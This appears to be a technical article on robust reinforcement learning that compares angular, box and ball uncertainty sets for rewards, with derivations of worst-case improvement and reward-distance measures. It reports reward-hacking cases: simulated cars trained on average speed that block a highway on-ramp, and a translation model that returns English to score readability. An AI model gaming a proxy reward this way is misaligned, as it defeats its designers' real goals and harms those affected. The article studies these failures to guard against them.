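# Angular uncertainty sets for rewards in robust reinforcement learning, compared with box and ball sets

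## Reward uncertainty and worst-case planning

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program or machine that acts in some environment) learns behaviour that earns a high total of numerical rewards. Somebody has to write the reward function that determines these rewards, or estimate it from data, so it may be wrong. Robust reinforcement learning with uncertain rewards therefore considers a set of reward functions, any of which might express what the designer wants, and looks for behaviour that does well even under the one that gives it the lowest total.

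The policy that worst-case planning produces depends heavily on the shape of the uncertainty set. A box set bounds the error in each entry of the reward function separately, and a ball set bounds the total error. An angular set treats the reward function as a vector and bounds the angle between it and the designer's reward function.

### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, an initial distribution μ₀ over states, a reward function R(s, a), a discount factor γ (at least 0 and below 1), and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever came before. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its discounted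 return is

J_R(π) = (1 − γ) E_π[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ],

where the expectation runs over the states and actions that π produces. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much. The factor (1 − γ) puts the return on the scale of a single reward, so that a constant reward of 1 gives a return of 1. Conventions differ on this: Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, include the factor, while Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, leave it out. Either way the ranking of policies is the same.

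The formula mixes two things, what the policy does and how much each act is worth, and it pays to separate them. Define the occupancy measure of π as the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair:

η^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

Its entries are non-negative and add up to 1. The expected reward at time t is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of the pair times its reward. Weighting by (1 − γ)γ^t, adding over t and collecting the terms that multiply each R(s, a) leaves exactly η^π(s, a). So if one writes the reward function as a reward vector with one entry per state-action pair, the return is an inner product:

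J_R(π) = Σ_{s,a} η^π(s, a) R(s, a) = ⟨η^π, R⟩.

The geometry of angular, box and ball sets depends on this identity. The return is linear in each of two vectors, one determined by the policy and the other by the reward.

Not every list of frequencies is achievable. The time spent in a state has to match the rate at which the process starts there or arrives there, so for every state s′

Σ_a η(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) η(s, a).

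Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derives these flow equations and shows that, together with non-negativity, they describe the achievable occupancy measures exactly. Because these constraints are linear, the achievable measures form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, and its dimension is |S|(|A| − 1), as Karwowski and colleagues note. Any point of the polytope converts back into a policy, in which the probability of action a in state s is η(s, a) divided by the total for state s.

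Planning with a known reward therefore means maximising ⟨η, R⟩ over a polytope. This is a linear programme, so some corner always attains the maximum. The same problem looks much harder when written in terms of action probabilities, because the return then contains products of probabilities from successive decisions.

### Why plan against a set of rewards

The true reward is the unknown function that expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the function the designer has. The two can differ in traffic control, for example. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) note in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that a designer who wants less congestion could measure it as long commutes or as low average vehicle speed. When they trained on speed instead of commute time, the true reward fell and behaviour changed sharply.

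Laidlaw and colleagues returned to this simulator, in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. Their true reward was the negative of total commute time, and their proxy was average speed. The two rewards correlate clearly on the states and actions that a human-like driving policy visits, so speed looks like a sensible proxy. But the cars trained on average speed learned to block the highway on-ramp. Highway traffic flowed freely and average speed rose, while the drivers on the ramp waited indefinitely. The median true reward over five training runs was about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for the human-like policy and −930 for cars trained on the true reward.

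Laidlaw and colleagues treat this as reward hacking, which means optimising a plausible proxy until the true reward falls below that of a reference policy. A reference policy is a known policy, here the human-like one, whose return is the baseline.

A designer can patch the proxy after the failure has happened, but foreseeing the failure is harder. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give some reasons: people find it difficult to turn preferences into precise numbers, they must do so for every state and action, and they easily confuse a state's immediate worth with its usefulness for reaching other good states.

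The designer's testing can also reveal only so much. In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. A reward function that heavily penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour in her lava-free tests. Her reward function is therefore good evidence of what she wants on grass and dirt, but almost no evidence of what she wants on lava.

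An uncertainty set, written 𝓡, contains the reward functions that the planner treats as possible. The planner could instead put a probability distribution over them and maximise the expected return, but the spread of the distribution would then not affect its choice of policy. Return is linear in the reward, so a policy's expected return equals its return under the average reward vector. Worst-case planning does respond to the spread. Its drawback, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede, is that a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain because it might be lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

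### Maximin and regret

The maximin policy is the one whose return under the worst reward in the set is highest. It solves

max_π min_{R ∈ 𝓡} ⟨η^π, R⟩.

Researchers often describe the inner minimisation as an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the reward. For a fixed reward the return is linear in η, and a minimum of linear functions is concave, so every local maximum of the outer problem is a global maximum. If 𝓡 is a finite list of rewards, the problem is still a linear programme: maximise a number t subject to ⟨η, R⟩ ≥ t for each R on the list. Grand-Clément shows that polytopes of rewards also give linear programmes, and that other well-behaved convex sets give convex ones. For angular sets, boxes and balls, the inner minimum has a closed form.

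Unlike in ordinary planning, the best policy may have to randomise. Grand-Clément gives a minimal example with one state, two actions and two possible reward vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A policy that takes the first action with probability x has a worst-case return of min(x, 1 − x), which is highest at x = 1/2. Both deterministic policies have a worst-case return of 0. An agent that saw its rewards would learn after one step which vector applied and could then take the better action, but an agent trained on a proxy never observes the true reward.

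Regret is a different criterion. The regret of a policy under a reward R is the return it loses compared with the best policy for that same R:

regret(π, R) = max_{π′} ⟨η^{π′}, R⟩ − ⟨η^π, R⟩.

The minimax-regret policy minimizes the largest regret over the set. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses this definition for collections of decision processes that may differ in their transitions and starting distributions as well as their rewards.

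Maximin and minimax regret can lead to very different policies. Suppose there are two actions and the reward vector is either (1, 0) or (1, 10). The maximin policy always takes the first action, which guarantees a return of 1 but falls 9 short of the best possible return if the second vector is the true one. The minimax-regret policy takes the second action with probability 0.9, and its expected regret is at most 0.9 under either vector. Regan and Boutilier favour regret because a low return under some reward then counts against a policy only if another policy would have done better under that reward, whereas maximin gives weight to unfavourable rewards even when no policy could do much about them.

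Regret takes more computation, however. The adversary now picks a reward and a rival policy together, so the inner problem loses its simple structure. The exact method of Regan and Boutilier solves a series of mixed-integer programmes with an integer variable for every state-action pair.

### Worst-case return and worst-case improvement

Between these two criteria lies a third, which compares the policy with a fixed reference policy π_ref instead of with the best policy for each reward:

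max_π min_{R ∈ 𝓡} ⟨η^π − η^{π_ref}, R⟩.

Worst-case improvement is a policy's smallest gain in return over a reference policy across the uncertainty set. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) studies this objective for uncertain transitions. The reference policy scores 0 against itself, so the optimum is never negative, and the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference policy if the true model lies in the set. Maximizing worst-case return does not guarantee this. For example, if the possible reward vectors for two actions are (1, 0) and (1, 10), the maximin policy takes the first action. If the reference policy always takes the second, the maximin policy does worse by 9 under the second vector.

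A worked example from Petrik and colleagues shows that the criteria can also part ways when both avoid harm. Their two scenarios differ in transitions, but the same returns would arise from two candidate rewards:

| Policy | Return in scenario 1 | Return in scenario 2 | Worst-case return | Worst-case improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First alternative | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
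| Second alternative | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Equal mixture of the alternatives | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Maximising worst-case return selects the second alternative, while maximising worst-case improvement selects the mixture, the only policy in the table that beats the reference policy in both scenarios. Improvement needs to be measured with both policies in the same scenario. Petrik and colleagues criticise the common test that compares the new policy's lowest possible return with the old policy's highest, because under enough uncertainty even the old policy would fail when compared with itself.

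Adding a constant to every entry of a reward vector changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same. But if the constants differ across the candidates in 𝓡, they can change which candidate is worst, and therefore which policy is maximin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. If every candidate reward is shifted so that the second action scores 0, the worst-case planner chooses that action unless the first is better under every candidate. This makes the second action the reference policy, even though the zero point usually has no meaning. The improvement criterion avoids this because the constants cancel.

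Something similar happens when an agent learns its rewards from human comparisons, because such data reveal only differences between rewards. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) therefore subtracts the return of a reference distribution before taking the worst case.

Worst-case return and worst-case improvement over the reference policy differ only by a constant when the reference policy has the same return under every reward in the set. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses such a set, in which every candidate reward has the same mean under the reference policy. Subtracting that mean from the maximin return therefore gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. In a set without this property, a guarantee about return does not directly address reward hacking,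 because reward hacking depends on improvement over the reference policy.

Optimizing for worst-case improvement creates a bias towards leaving things as they are. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that, for one-off treatment decisions, the optimal rule keeps the baseline decision wherever the range of possible treatment effects includes zero.

### A three-action example

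A decision process with one state and three actions is small enough to draw. The state never changes, so the occupancy measure of a policy is just its list of action probabilities (p₁, p₂, p₃). Let the proxy reward be (1, 0, −1), which gives a proxy return of p₁ − p₃, and let the reference policy take each action with probability 1/3. Its proxy return is 0. The three probabilities add up to 1, so the polytope of occupancy measures is a flat triangle with one deterministic policy at each corner:

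```
                 a2
                 /\
                /  \
               /    \
              /      \
             /        \
            /    o---->\     direction of the proxy (1, 0, −1)
           /            \
          /              \
         /________________\
       a3                  a1

       o = reference policy (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)
```

The proxy's entries sum to zero, so its vector lies in the plane of the triangle, and it is parallel to the edge from a3 to a1. Moving from the reference policy in the proxy's direction reaches the triangle's boundary at (2/3, 1/3, 0), a policy that never takes the third action and has a proxy return of 2/3. The corner a1 has the highest proxy return, 1, but the direction from the reference policy to a1 is 30 degrees away from the proxy's direction.

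A true reward does not have to lie in this plane. Any reward vector splits into its average entry, repeated three times, and a remainder whose entries add up to zero. The average is the return of the reference policy. The remainder lies in the plane of the triangle, and it alone determines how much any other policy improves on the reference policy.

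## The argument for constraining direction rather than size

In the three-action example, only the part of the true reward that lies in the plane of the triangle affects how much a policy improves on the reference policy. The argument for angular sets extends this observation to Markov decision processes in general. It has four premises:

1. What matters about a reward function is how it ranks policies.
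2. The ranking stays the same if one multiplies the reward by a positive number, adds a constant, or adds potential shaping, a particular kind of bonus for moving between states.
3. Once these changes are out of the way, the ranking depends only on the direction of the reward vector.
4. A designer can sometimes bound the error in direction without knowing the scale of the true reward.

If the premises hold, an uncertainty set should limit the angle between the proxy and the true reward but need not limit the distance between them.

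The argument concerns the ranking of all policies, not just the choice of the best one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of why the full ranking matters. An agent can reach state A, B or C, and the user prefers them in that order, but the agent has learned a reward that ranks A first and C above B. It goes to A, so its behaviour looks right. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

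### Changes that preserve the ranking

Multiplying a reward by a positive number k multiplies every policy's return by k, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding a constant to the reward also leaves the ranking unchanged.

Potential shaping starts from a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to each state. The reward for moving from s to s′ then grows by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A designer might use it to encourage progress, by giving states near a goal a higher potential. Averaged over the next state, the extra reward for a state-action pair is F(s, a) = γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the flow equations for occupancy measures give its contribution to the return in one line:

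⟨η^π, F⟩ = Σ_{s′} Φ(s′) [ γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) η^π(s, a) − Σ_a η^π(s′, a) ] = −(1 − γ) Σ_{s′} μ₀(s′) Φ(s′).

The right-hand side does not depend on the policy. Along a single trajectory, the agent gains the potential of each state on arrival and loses it, at the same discount, on departure, so only the potential of the starting state remains. Gleave and colleagues point out that adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with the constant potential c/(γ − 1).

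*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies. It also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added term can make the resulting policy suboptimal.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) states that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling, and changes in how the reward depends on the next state that preserve its average for each state-action pair. The last kind of change does not affect a reward vector with one entry per state-action pair, because each entry is already that average.

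### Why a direction is all that remains

Policies are ranked by their returns, and the returns of π and π′ differ by ⟨η^π − η^π′, R⟩. Let D be the span of all the differences η^π − η^π′. If every state is reachable, D has dimension |S|(|A| − 1), the same as the polytope of occupancy measures. Reward vectors have |S||A| entries, which leaves |S| dimensions perpendicular to D.

Potential shaping terms span exactly those dimensions. A potential has one free number Φ(s) for each state, and different potentials give different shaping terms when γ is below 1. Every shaping term is perpendicular to D because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. Projecting a reward vector onto D, which means taking the nearest vector in D, therefore removes all shaping, including any constant added to the reward, and nothing else. R_D denotes the projected vector.

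Policy π is better than π′ when ⟨η^π − η^π′, R_D⟩ is positive, so multiplying R_D by a positive constant does not change the ranking of policies. The ranking also determines the direction of R_D, unless R_D = 0, in which case all policies tie. From a point inside the polytope, one can move a short distance in any direction within D, and the ranking determines which directions raise the return. These directions form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to R_D.

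The distance between two reward vectors does not determine how similarly they rank policies. Skalse and colleagues observe that R and a large positive multiple of R can be arbitrarily far apart yet rank policies identically, while a tiny positive multiple of R and its negative are close together but rank them in opposite orders. We can therefore infer little about behaviour from a bound on distance unless we know how long the vectors are.

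### Which space to project onto

Karwowski and colleagues define the projected angle between two rewards as the angle between their projections onto the span of the polytope of occupancy measures. They state that this angle is zero if and only if the two rewards rank policies identically, but the angle as defined does not quite have that property. They kept the same definition in the version published at the 2024 ICLR conference.

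The polytope's affine hull does not pass through the origin, so the polytope's span contains the occupancy measures as well as the differences between them and is one dimension larger than D. Projecting a reward onto this larger space therefore fails to remove an added constant.

In the three-action example, the span is the whole of three-dimensional space, so the projection changes nothing. The rewards (1, 0, −1) and (2, 1, 0) differ by a constant and so rank all policies identically, yet the angle between them is about 51 degrees. The rewards (11, 10, 9) and (9, 10, 11) rank policies in opposite orders, yet they are only about 9 degrees apart. Rewards separated by an angle of zero still rank policies identically, but so can rewards separated by a large angle, and a small nonzero angle alone does not guarantee similar rankings.

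Projecting onto D solves the problem. The angle is then 0 degrees for the first pair of rewards and 180 degrees for the second. Karwowski and colleagues probably intended D, because the proof in their appendix uses the smallest flat space containing the polytope, and the directions of that space are those of D. With this correction, their result holds for all rewards under which some policy does better than another.

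A reward vector is the sum of R_D and a shaping term, which adds the same unknown amount to every policy's return. A bound on the angle in D therefore constrains differences between returns but not the returns themselves. If a set contains every reward within some angle of the proxy and does not restrict the shaping term, every policy's worst-case return is minus infinity. Worst-case improvement over a reference policy is still well defined because the unknown amount cancels.

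A planner who wants to work with returns has to assume a value for that amount. Liu and colleagues, for example, fix a common mean for their candidate rewards. They also fix a common standard deviation under the reference policy. Neither number affects which policy is best, because the mean shifts all worst-case returns equally and the standard deviation only scales their distances from the mean.

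Fixing the length of the candidate rewards can change the maximin policy. Karwowski and colleagues say that it loses no generality, because rescaling a reward does not affect its ranking of policies. That is true of each reward separately, but a maximin planner compares returns under different rewards. In the earlier example with candidates (1, 0) and (0, 1), the maximin policy takes each action with probability 1/2. If the second candidate becomes (0, 10), each candidate still ranks policies as before, but the maximin policy takes the first action with probability 10/11.

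Fixing the length is harmless if the true reward could have the same range of lengths in every direction. The adversary would then choose the shortest length against a policy whose worst-case improvement is positive and the longest against one whose worst-case improvement is negative, which would rank the policies in the same order as a single fixed length. But a designer may suspect that the true reward is larger in some directions than in others, perhaps because those directions include a disaster that the proxy omits. Constraining only the angle would then leave out information that the planner should use.

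### What a small angle guarantees

Premise 3 gives the meaning of an angle of zero. Justifying a set of rewards at small positive angles also requires knowing how much harm a difference that small can do. Two existing measures of distance between rewards help determine this.

Gleave and colleagues designed the first, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), for cases in which the transition probabilities may be unknown or may change. EPIC removes shaping by replacing each reward function with a standard version:

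C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ].

Here the user draws the states S and S′ and the action A independently from chosen distributions. If shaping raises the potential of s, the first term falls and the term −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount. In a problem with one state, the formula subtracts the average reward over the actions.

EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards, over transitions from a chosen coverage distribution, and reports the Pearson distance √((1 − ρ)/2). A correlation is the cosine of the angle θ between two mean-centred vectors, so the distance equals sin(θ/2) by the half-angle formula. For example, a true reward of (1, 0, 0) is at an angle of 30 degrees to the proxy (1, 0, −1) once both have mean zero, so the correlation is 0.87 and the distance is 0.26. The distance is 0.71 for uncorrelated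 rewards and 1 for opposite ones. In larger problems, θ generally differs from the angle in D, because EPIC weights transitions by the coverage distribution, whether or not they are possible.

Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent follows the best policy for reward R_B when the true reward is R_A, its regret is at most

16 K ‖R_A‖₂ D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ),

with returns measured without the factor (1 − γ). The number K describes coverage: K times the coverage probability of a transition must be at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at any given time. A uniform coverage distribution guarantees K ≤ |S|²|A|, which for 100 states and 4 actions is 40,000. The bound shows that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but in problems of any size it will rarely be tight enough to use.

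Skalse and colleagues object that the norm of R_A can be huge even when the best and worst policies have almost the same return, so a bound proportional to that norm may permit a loss as large as the whole difference between those returns. They also object that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically, because it does not remove differences that average out over the next state.

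Their own family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), removes those differences as well as shaping, divides each reward by its norm, and then measures how far apart the results are. Suppose R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Skalse and colleagues prove that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max_π J₁(π) − min_π J₁(π)) · d(R₁, R₂),

where J₁ is the return under R₁ and the constant U depends on the environment. They also prove a lower bound of the same form: for any two rewards, some pair of policies loses at least a fixed multiple of the distance. A small STARC distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss relative to the range of returns. All distances with both properties agree up to constant factors, and the angle in D is one of them.

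U comes from a short calculation. Suppose the angle in D between the proxy and the true reward R is θ, at most 90 degrees, and an agent changes policy without lowering its proxy return. The return from the component of R along the proxy cannot fall, so any loss of true return must come from the perpendicular component, which has length ‖R_D‖ sin θ. The loss is at most this length times the distance between the two policies' occupancy measures. The range of true returns is at least ‖R_D‖ times the polytope's smallest width. The loss as a share of that range is therefore at most sin θ times the polytope's diameter divided by its smallest width.

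For the triangle that ratio is about 1.15, so an angle of 10 degrees limits the loss to at most 20% of the range. But if some state is hard to reach under any policy, its entries in the occupancy measure can barely vary, so the polytope is thin and the ratio is large. The same angle can therefore give a weaker guarantee in such an environment.

The STARC lower bound is possible only because the distance depends on the environment. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, because if the next state is random regardless of what the agent does and rewards depend only on states, all policies have the same return however much the rewards differ.

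Skalse and colleagues also compared 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, compared with 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same norm. DARD, a variant of EPIC that uses the transition probabilities (Wulfe and colleagues, 2022, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*), reached 0.782. Switching the STARC distance from squared to absolute differences raised its correlation to 0.873. The ordinary Euclidean angle is therefore a reasonable measure of error, but the theory does not single it out, and another measure did best in these tests.

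### Bounding the direction without knowing the scale

The fourth premise relies on correlation having no units. Suppose an expert scores a sample of state-action pairs for how good they are. The correlation between these scores and the proxy reward is the same whether the expert uses a scale from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100, so nobody has to decide how to convert the scores into units of proxy reward. A box or a ball requires that conversion because its bounds are in units of reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from such a correlation when an expensive method of evaluating the true reward exists, or inferring it from the learning algorithm and the amount of data when the proxy is itself learned.

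The sample determines what such an estimate covers. In an online discussion with Karwowski and colleagues, critics objected that the angle gives every state-action pair equal weight, so two rewards could be close because they agree on a vast number of improbable states, even if they disagree on the few that matter. One of the researchers replied that equal weights follow naturally from the mathematics and express similarity across most states and actions. The same researcher conceded that people usually judge a proxy by the behaviour they have seen, and that a proxy that looks close on that behaviour may be far away by the paper's measure.

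Premises 2 and 3 do not depend on the weights, as long as every pair has a positive weight. One can define the projection and the angle with a weighted inner product, and the angle between two rewards is zero in exactly the same cases. Other angles change, so "within 20 degrees" is a different assumption under each weighting. A designer who has evidence about only some of the pairs has no bound on the angle under a weighting that includes the rest.

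### Where scale matters

Premise 1 fails when something other than the ranking of returns affects the choice of policy. A common case is training with a penalty for departing from an initial policy π₀. The usual penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a single decision, such as which answer y to give to a prompt x, the optimal policy is

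π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(R(y | x)/β),

as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. Take two answers that π₀ gives equally often and whose rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, the trained policy favours the better answer by about 2.7 to 1. Doubling all rewards raises this to 7.4 to 1, even though the ranking of the answers is the same.

Only the ratio of the penalty β to the reward scale matters here, as *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) makes explicit. It also shows that training for m rounds, with each round taking the previous policy as its starting point, gives the same result as a single round with the penalty divided by m, or equivalently with the reward multiplied by m. The direction of the reward determines a curve of possible policies that starts at π₀, and the scale determines how far along the curve training goes. Constants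 added to the reward still cancel. The angular argument therefore still holds, but only if the designer sets β in proportion to the length of the proxy.

However, whether a policy meets a fixed threshold, such as a limit on expected cost or a minimum level of performance, depends on the absolute return, which the direction of the reward does not determine. Suppose a policy in the three-action example must earn a return of at least 1/2 under the reward (1, 0, −1). Any policy with p₁ − p₃ ≥ 1/2 qualifies. If the reward is halved but the threshold stays the same, only the policy that always takes the first action qualifies. If 1/2 is instead added to every entry of the original reward, all policies with p₁ ≥ p₃ qualify.

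Scale matters in a third way when the reward is a sum of several objectives. The overall scale of the sum still does not affect the ranking, but the relative scales of its parts determine its direction. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) studies this in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt, adds up the rewards of each, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, does not depend on the scale of the total. But if the rewards are uncorrelated, the advantage's correlation with each reward equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has almost no effect on training.

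Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect when they trained models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised the readability score of a small Llama model from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model returned a simple English sentence instead of a translation and scored 0.99 for readability. A language model judge preferred the GRPO-trained model to the original only 35.6% of the time. When they normalised each reward separately before adding them, the judge preferred the trained model 68.8% of the time. With two other base models, GRPO beat the original, but by less than separate normalisation did.

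*GDPO* (2026) also normalises each reward before summing. Both methods make the result independent of each reward's units, but they do so by weighting the objectives equally, which may not be what the designer wants.

An error in the relative scale of two objectives changes the direction of their sum, so an angular set can cover it. For two perpendicular objectives of equal length in D, if a designer weights them equally when the second should count double, the designed reward is about 18 degrees from the true one. With equal design weights, this angle is at most 45 degrees for any positive true weights.

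## The angular set and its worst-case reward

An angular set requires the true reward to point within a given angle of the proxy and to have a given length. The angle represents what the designer knows, and the length is fixed because a bound on direction alone gives no usable worst case.

Let R̂ be the proxy reward vector and R̂_D its projection onto D, the space of differences between occupancy measures. Let L be the length of R̂_D, which must be positive, and let u be the unit vector R̂_D / L. As before, the angle between two rewards is the angle between their projections onto D.

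The projection takes some computation. If Aη = b stands for the flow equations, with one row per state, then

R̂_D = R̂ − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A R̂.

In the three-action example, this just subtracts the average entry. Karwowski and colleagues use the formula but warn that it takes too much computation when there are many states. They sketch, but did not implement, an alternative that adds potential shaping to the proxy until the result is perpendicular to every possible shaping term.

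### The cone, the angular set and the fixed-angle set

Three sets of rewards share the same angle θ:

- The cone contains every reward whose angle to the proxy is at most θ, whatever its length.
- The angular set contains the rewards in the cone whose projection onto D has length L.
- The fixed-angle set contains the rewards in the angular set whose angle to the proxy is exactly θ.

If D has three dimensions, the angular set is a round cap on a sphere of radius L, and the fixed-angle set is the cap's rim. In the three-action example, D is a plane, so the angular set is an arc and the fixed-angle set is the arc's two endpoints.

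None of these sets restricts the part of the reward outside D, so the objective is to maximise the worst-case improvement over a reference policy. The change in occupancy is x = η^π − η^{π_ref}, and the improvement under a reward R is ⟨x, R⟩, which depends only on R_D because x lies in D.

Over the cone, the worst-case improvement is either minus infinity or 0. If some reward in the cone gives the policy a negative improvement, multiplying that reward by ever larger factors stays in the cone and sends the improvement to minus infinity. If no reward does, multiplying a reward by ever smaller positive factors brings the improvement as close to 0 as one likes. In the three-action example with θ = 45°, the cone therefore gives a score of 0 to the reference policy, to the policy that always takes the first action, and to the mixture (2/3, 1/3, 0), although the last two improve on the reference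 under every reward in the cone.

An upper limit on the length would prevent the fall to minus infinity but not the tie at 0, because the adversary could still shrink every favourable reward. Fixing the length solves both problems. Karwowski and colleagues use the proxy's own length, L. Choosing a different fixed length would multiply every worst-case improvement by the same factor and leave the best policy unchanged.

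### Deriving the worst case

Split the change in occupancy into a part along the proxy and a part across it:

x = x∥ u + x⊥, where x∥ = ⟨x, u⟩.

Here x∥ is a number, positive if the policy has a higher proxy return than the reference policy, and x⊥ is a vector in D perpendicular to u. The improvement in proxy return is L x∥. It does not depend on x⊥, which consists of changes in behaviour whose effects on the proxy return cancel out.

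A reward of length L at an angle φ to the proxy has the projection

R_D = L (cos φ · u + sin φ · v),

where v is some unit vector in D perpendicular to u. The improvement under this reward is

⟨x, R⟩ = L (cos φ · x∥ + sin φ · ⟨x⊥, v⟩).

The adversary chooses v and, in the angular set, also φ. Whatever the angle, ⟨x⊥, v⟩ is lowest when v points directly against x⊥, and it then equals −‖x⊥‖. In the fixed-angle set φ is θ, so the worst-case improvement is

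L (cos θ · x∥ − sin θ · ‖x⊥‖).

This holds for every policy and every θ from 0° to 180°, provided that D has at least two dimensions. (With one state and two actions, D is a line, and two rewards can only point the same way or opposite ways.)

Under the worst reward, a policy's gain is cos θ times its gain on the proxy, minus L sin θ for each unit of change perpendicular to the proxy. At 10°, the policy keeps 98% of its proxy gain and loses 17% of L per unit of perpendicular change. At 45°, both rates are 71%. Liu and colleagues obtain a formula of the same form for rewards with a fixed correlation r to the proxy, with r in place of cos θ and √(1 − r²) in place of sin θ.

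In the angular set, the adversary can choose any angle φ up to θ. Let ψ be the angle between x and the proxy, so that x∥ = ‖x‖ cos ψ and ‖x⊥‖ = ‖x‖ sin ψ. The worst improvement at angle φ is then L‖x‖ cos(ψ + φ), which falls as φ grows until ψ + φ reaches 180°. If ψ + θ is at most 180°, the adversary therefore chooses φ = θ, and the formula for the fixed-angle set applies. If ψ + θ is larger, the angular set contains a reward that points directly against x, so the worst-case improvement is −L‖x‖, and the fixed-angle formula would overestimate it.

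This exception does not affect the choice of policy when θ is below 90°. It arises only when ψ exceeds 90°, which means the policy has a lower proxy return than the reference policy. The formula and the correct value are then both negative, while the reference policy's value is 0, so such a policy is not maximin under either. The angular set and the fixed-angle set therefore have the same maximin policies at every angle below 90°.

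The angular and fixed-angle sets differ in their effect once θ exceeds 90°. For any change in occupancy, the angular set then contains some reward under which the change does harm, so the planner keeps the reference policy. In the fixed-angle set, every reward points partly against the proxy, and the planner can improve its worst-case reward by lowering the proxy return. At 180°, the fixed-angle set contains only the proxy's negative.

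When θ is below 90°, some policy is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy if the reference policy takes every action with positive probability and every state is reachable. The reference policy then lies inside the polytope of occupancy measures, so one can move some distance in the direction u. This move has no component perpendicular to the proxy, so its worst-case improvement is L x∥ cos θ, which is positive. The improvement may be small, because either the distance to the boundary or cos θ may be small.

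### The tangent form

Karwowski and colleagues state the result, their Proposition 4, with a tangent. Taking cos θ out of the worst-case improvement leaves

cos θ · [ L x∥ − tan θ · L ‖x⊥‖ ].

The bracket is the improvement in proxy return minus a penalty with coefficient κ = L tan θ. If cos θ is positive, maximising the bracket gives the same policy as maximising the whole expression. This step is why θ must be below 90°. The tangent is undefined at 90°, and above 90° cos θ is negative, so maximising the bracket would minimise the worst-case improvement under the formula. Karwowski and colleagues also write the objective as the parallel component minus κ times the perpendicular one, but after division by L the coefficient should be tan θ, which equals κ only when the proxy has length 1.

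A more serious difference is that their proposition concerns returns instead of improvements. It uses the occupancy measure η^π where the derivation above uses x, and it takes angles in the span of the polytope instead of in D. It also omits the condition on ψ + θ. When there is no reference policy that scores 0, violations of this condition can change which policy the formula selects.

Subtracting 3 from each entry of the three-action proxy gives an example with negative rewards, (−2, −3, −4). The polytope spans all of three-dimensional space, so with θ = 30° the set contains every vector of length √29 ≈ 5.39 within 30° of this proxy. One of these vectors has all three entries equal to −3.11. Every policy has a return of −3.11 under that reward, so no policy can have a higher worst-case return, and the uniform policy (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) attains this value. But the objective in the proposition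 is highest at (2/9, 1/3, 4/9), a policy that takes the action with the lowest proxy reward most often and has a worst-case return of −3.22.

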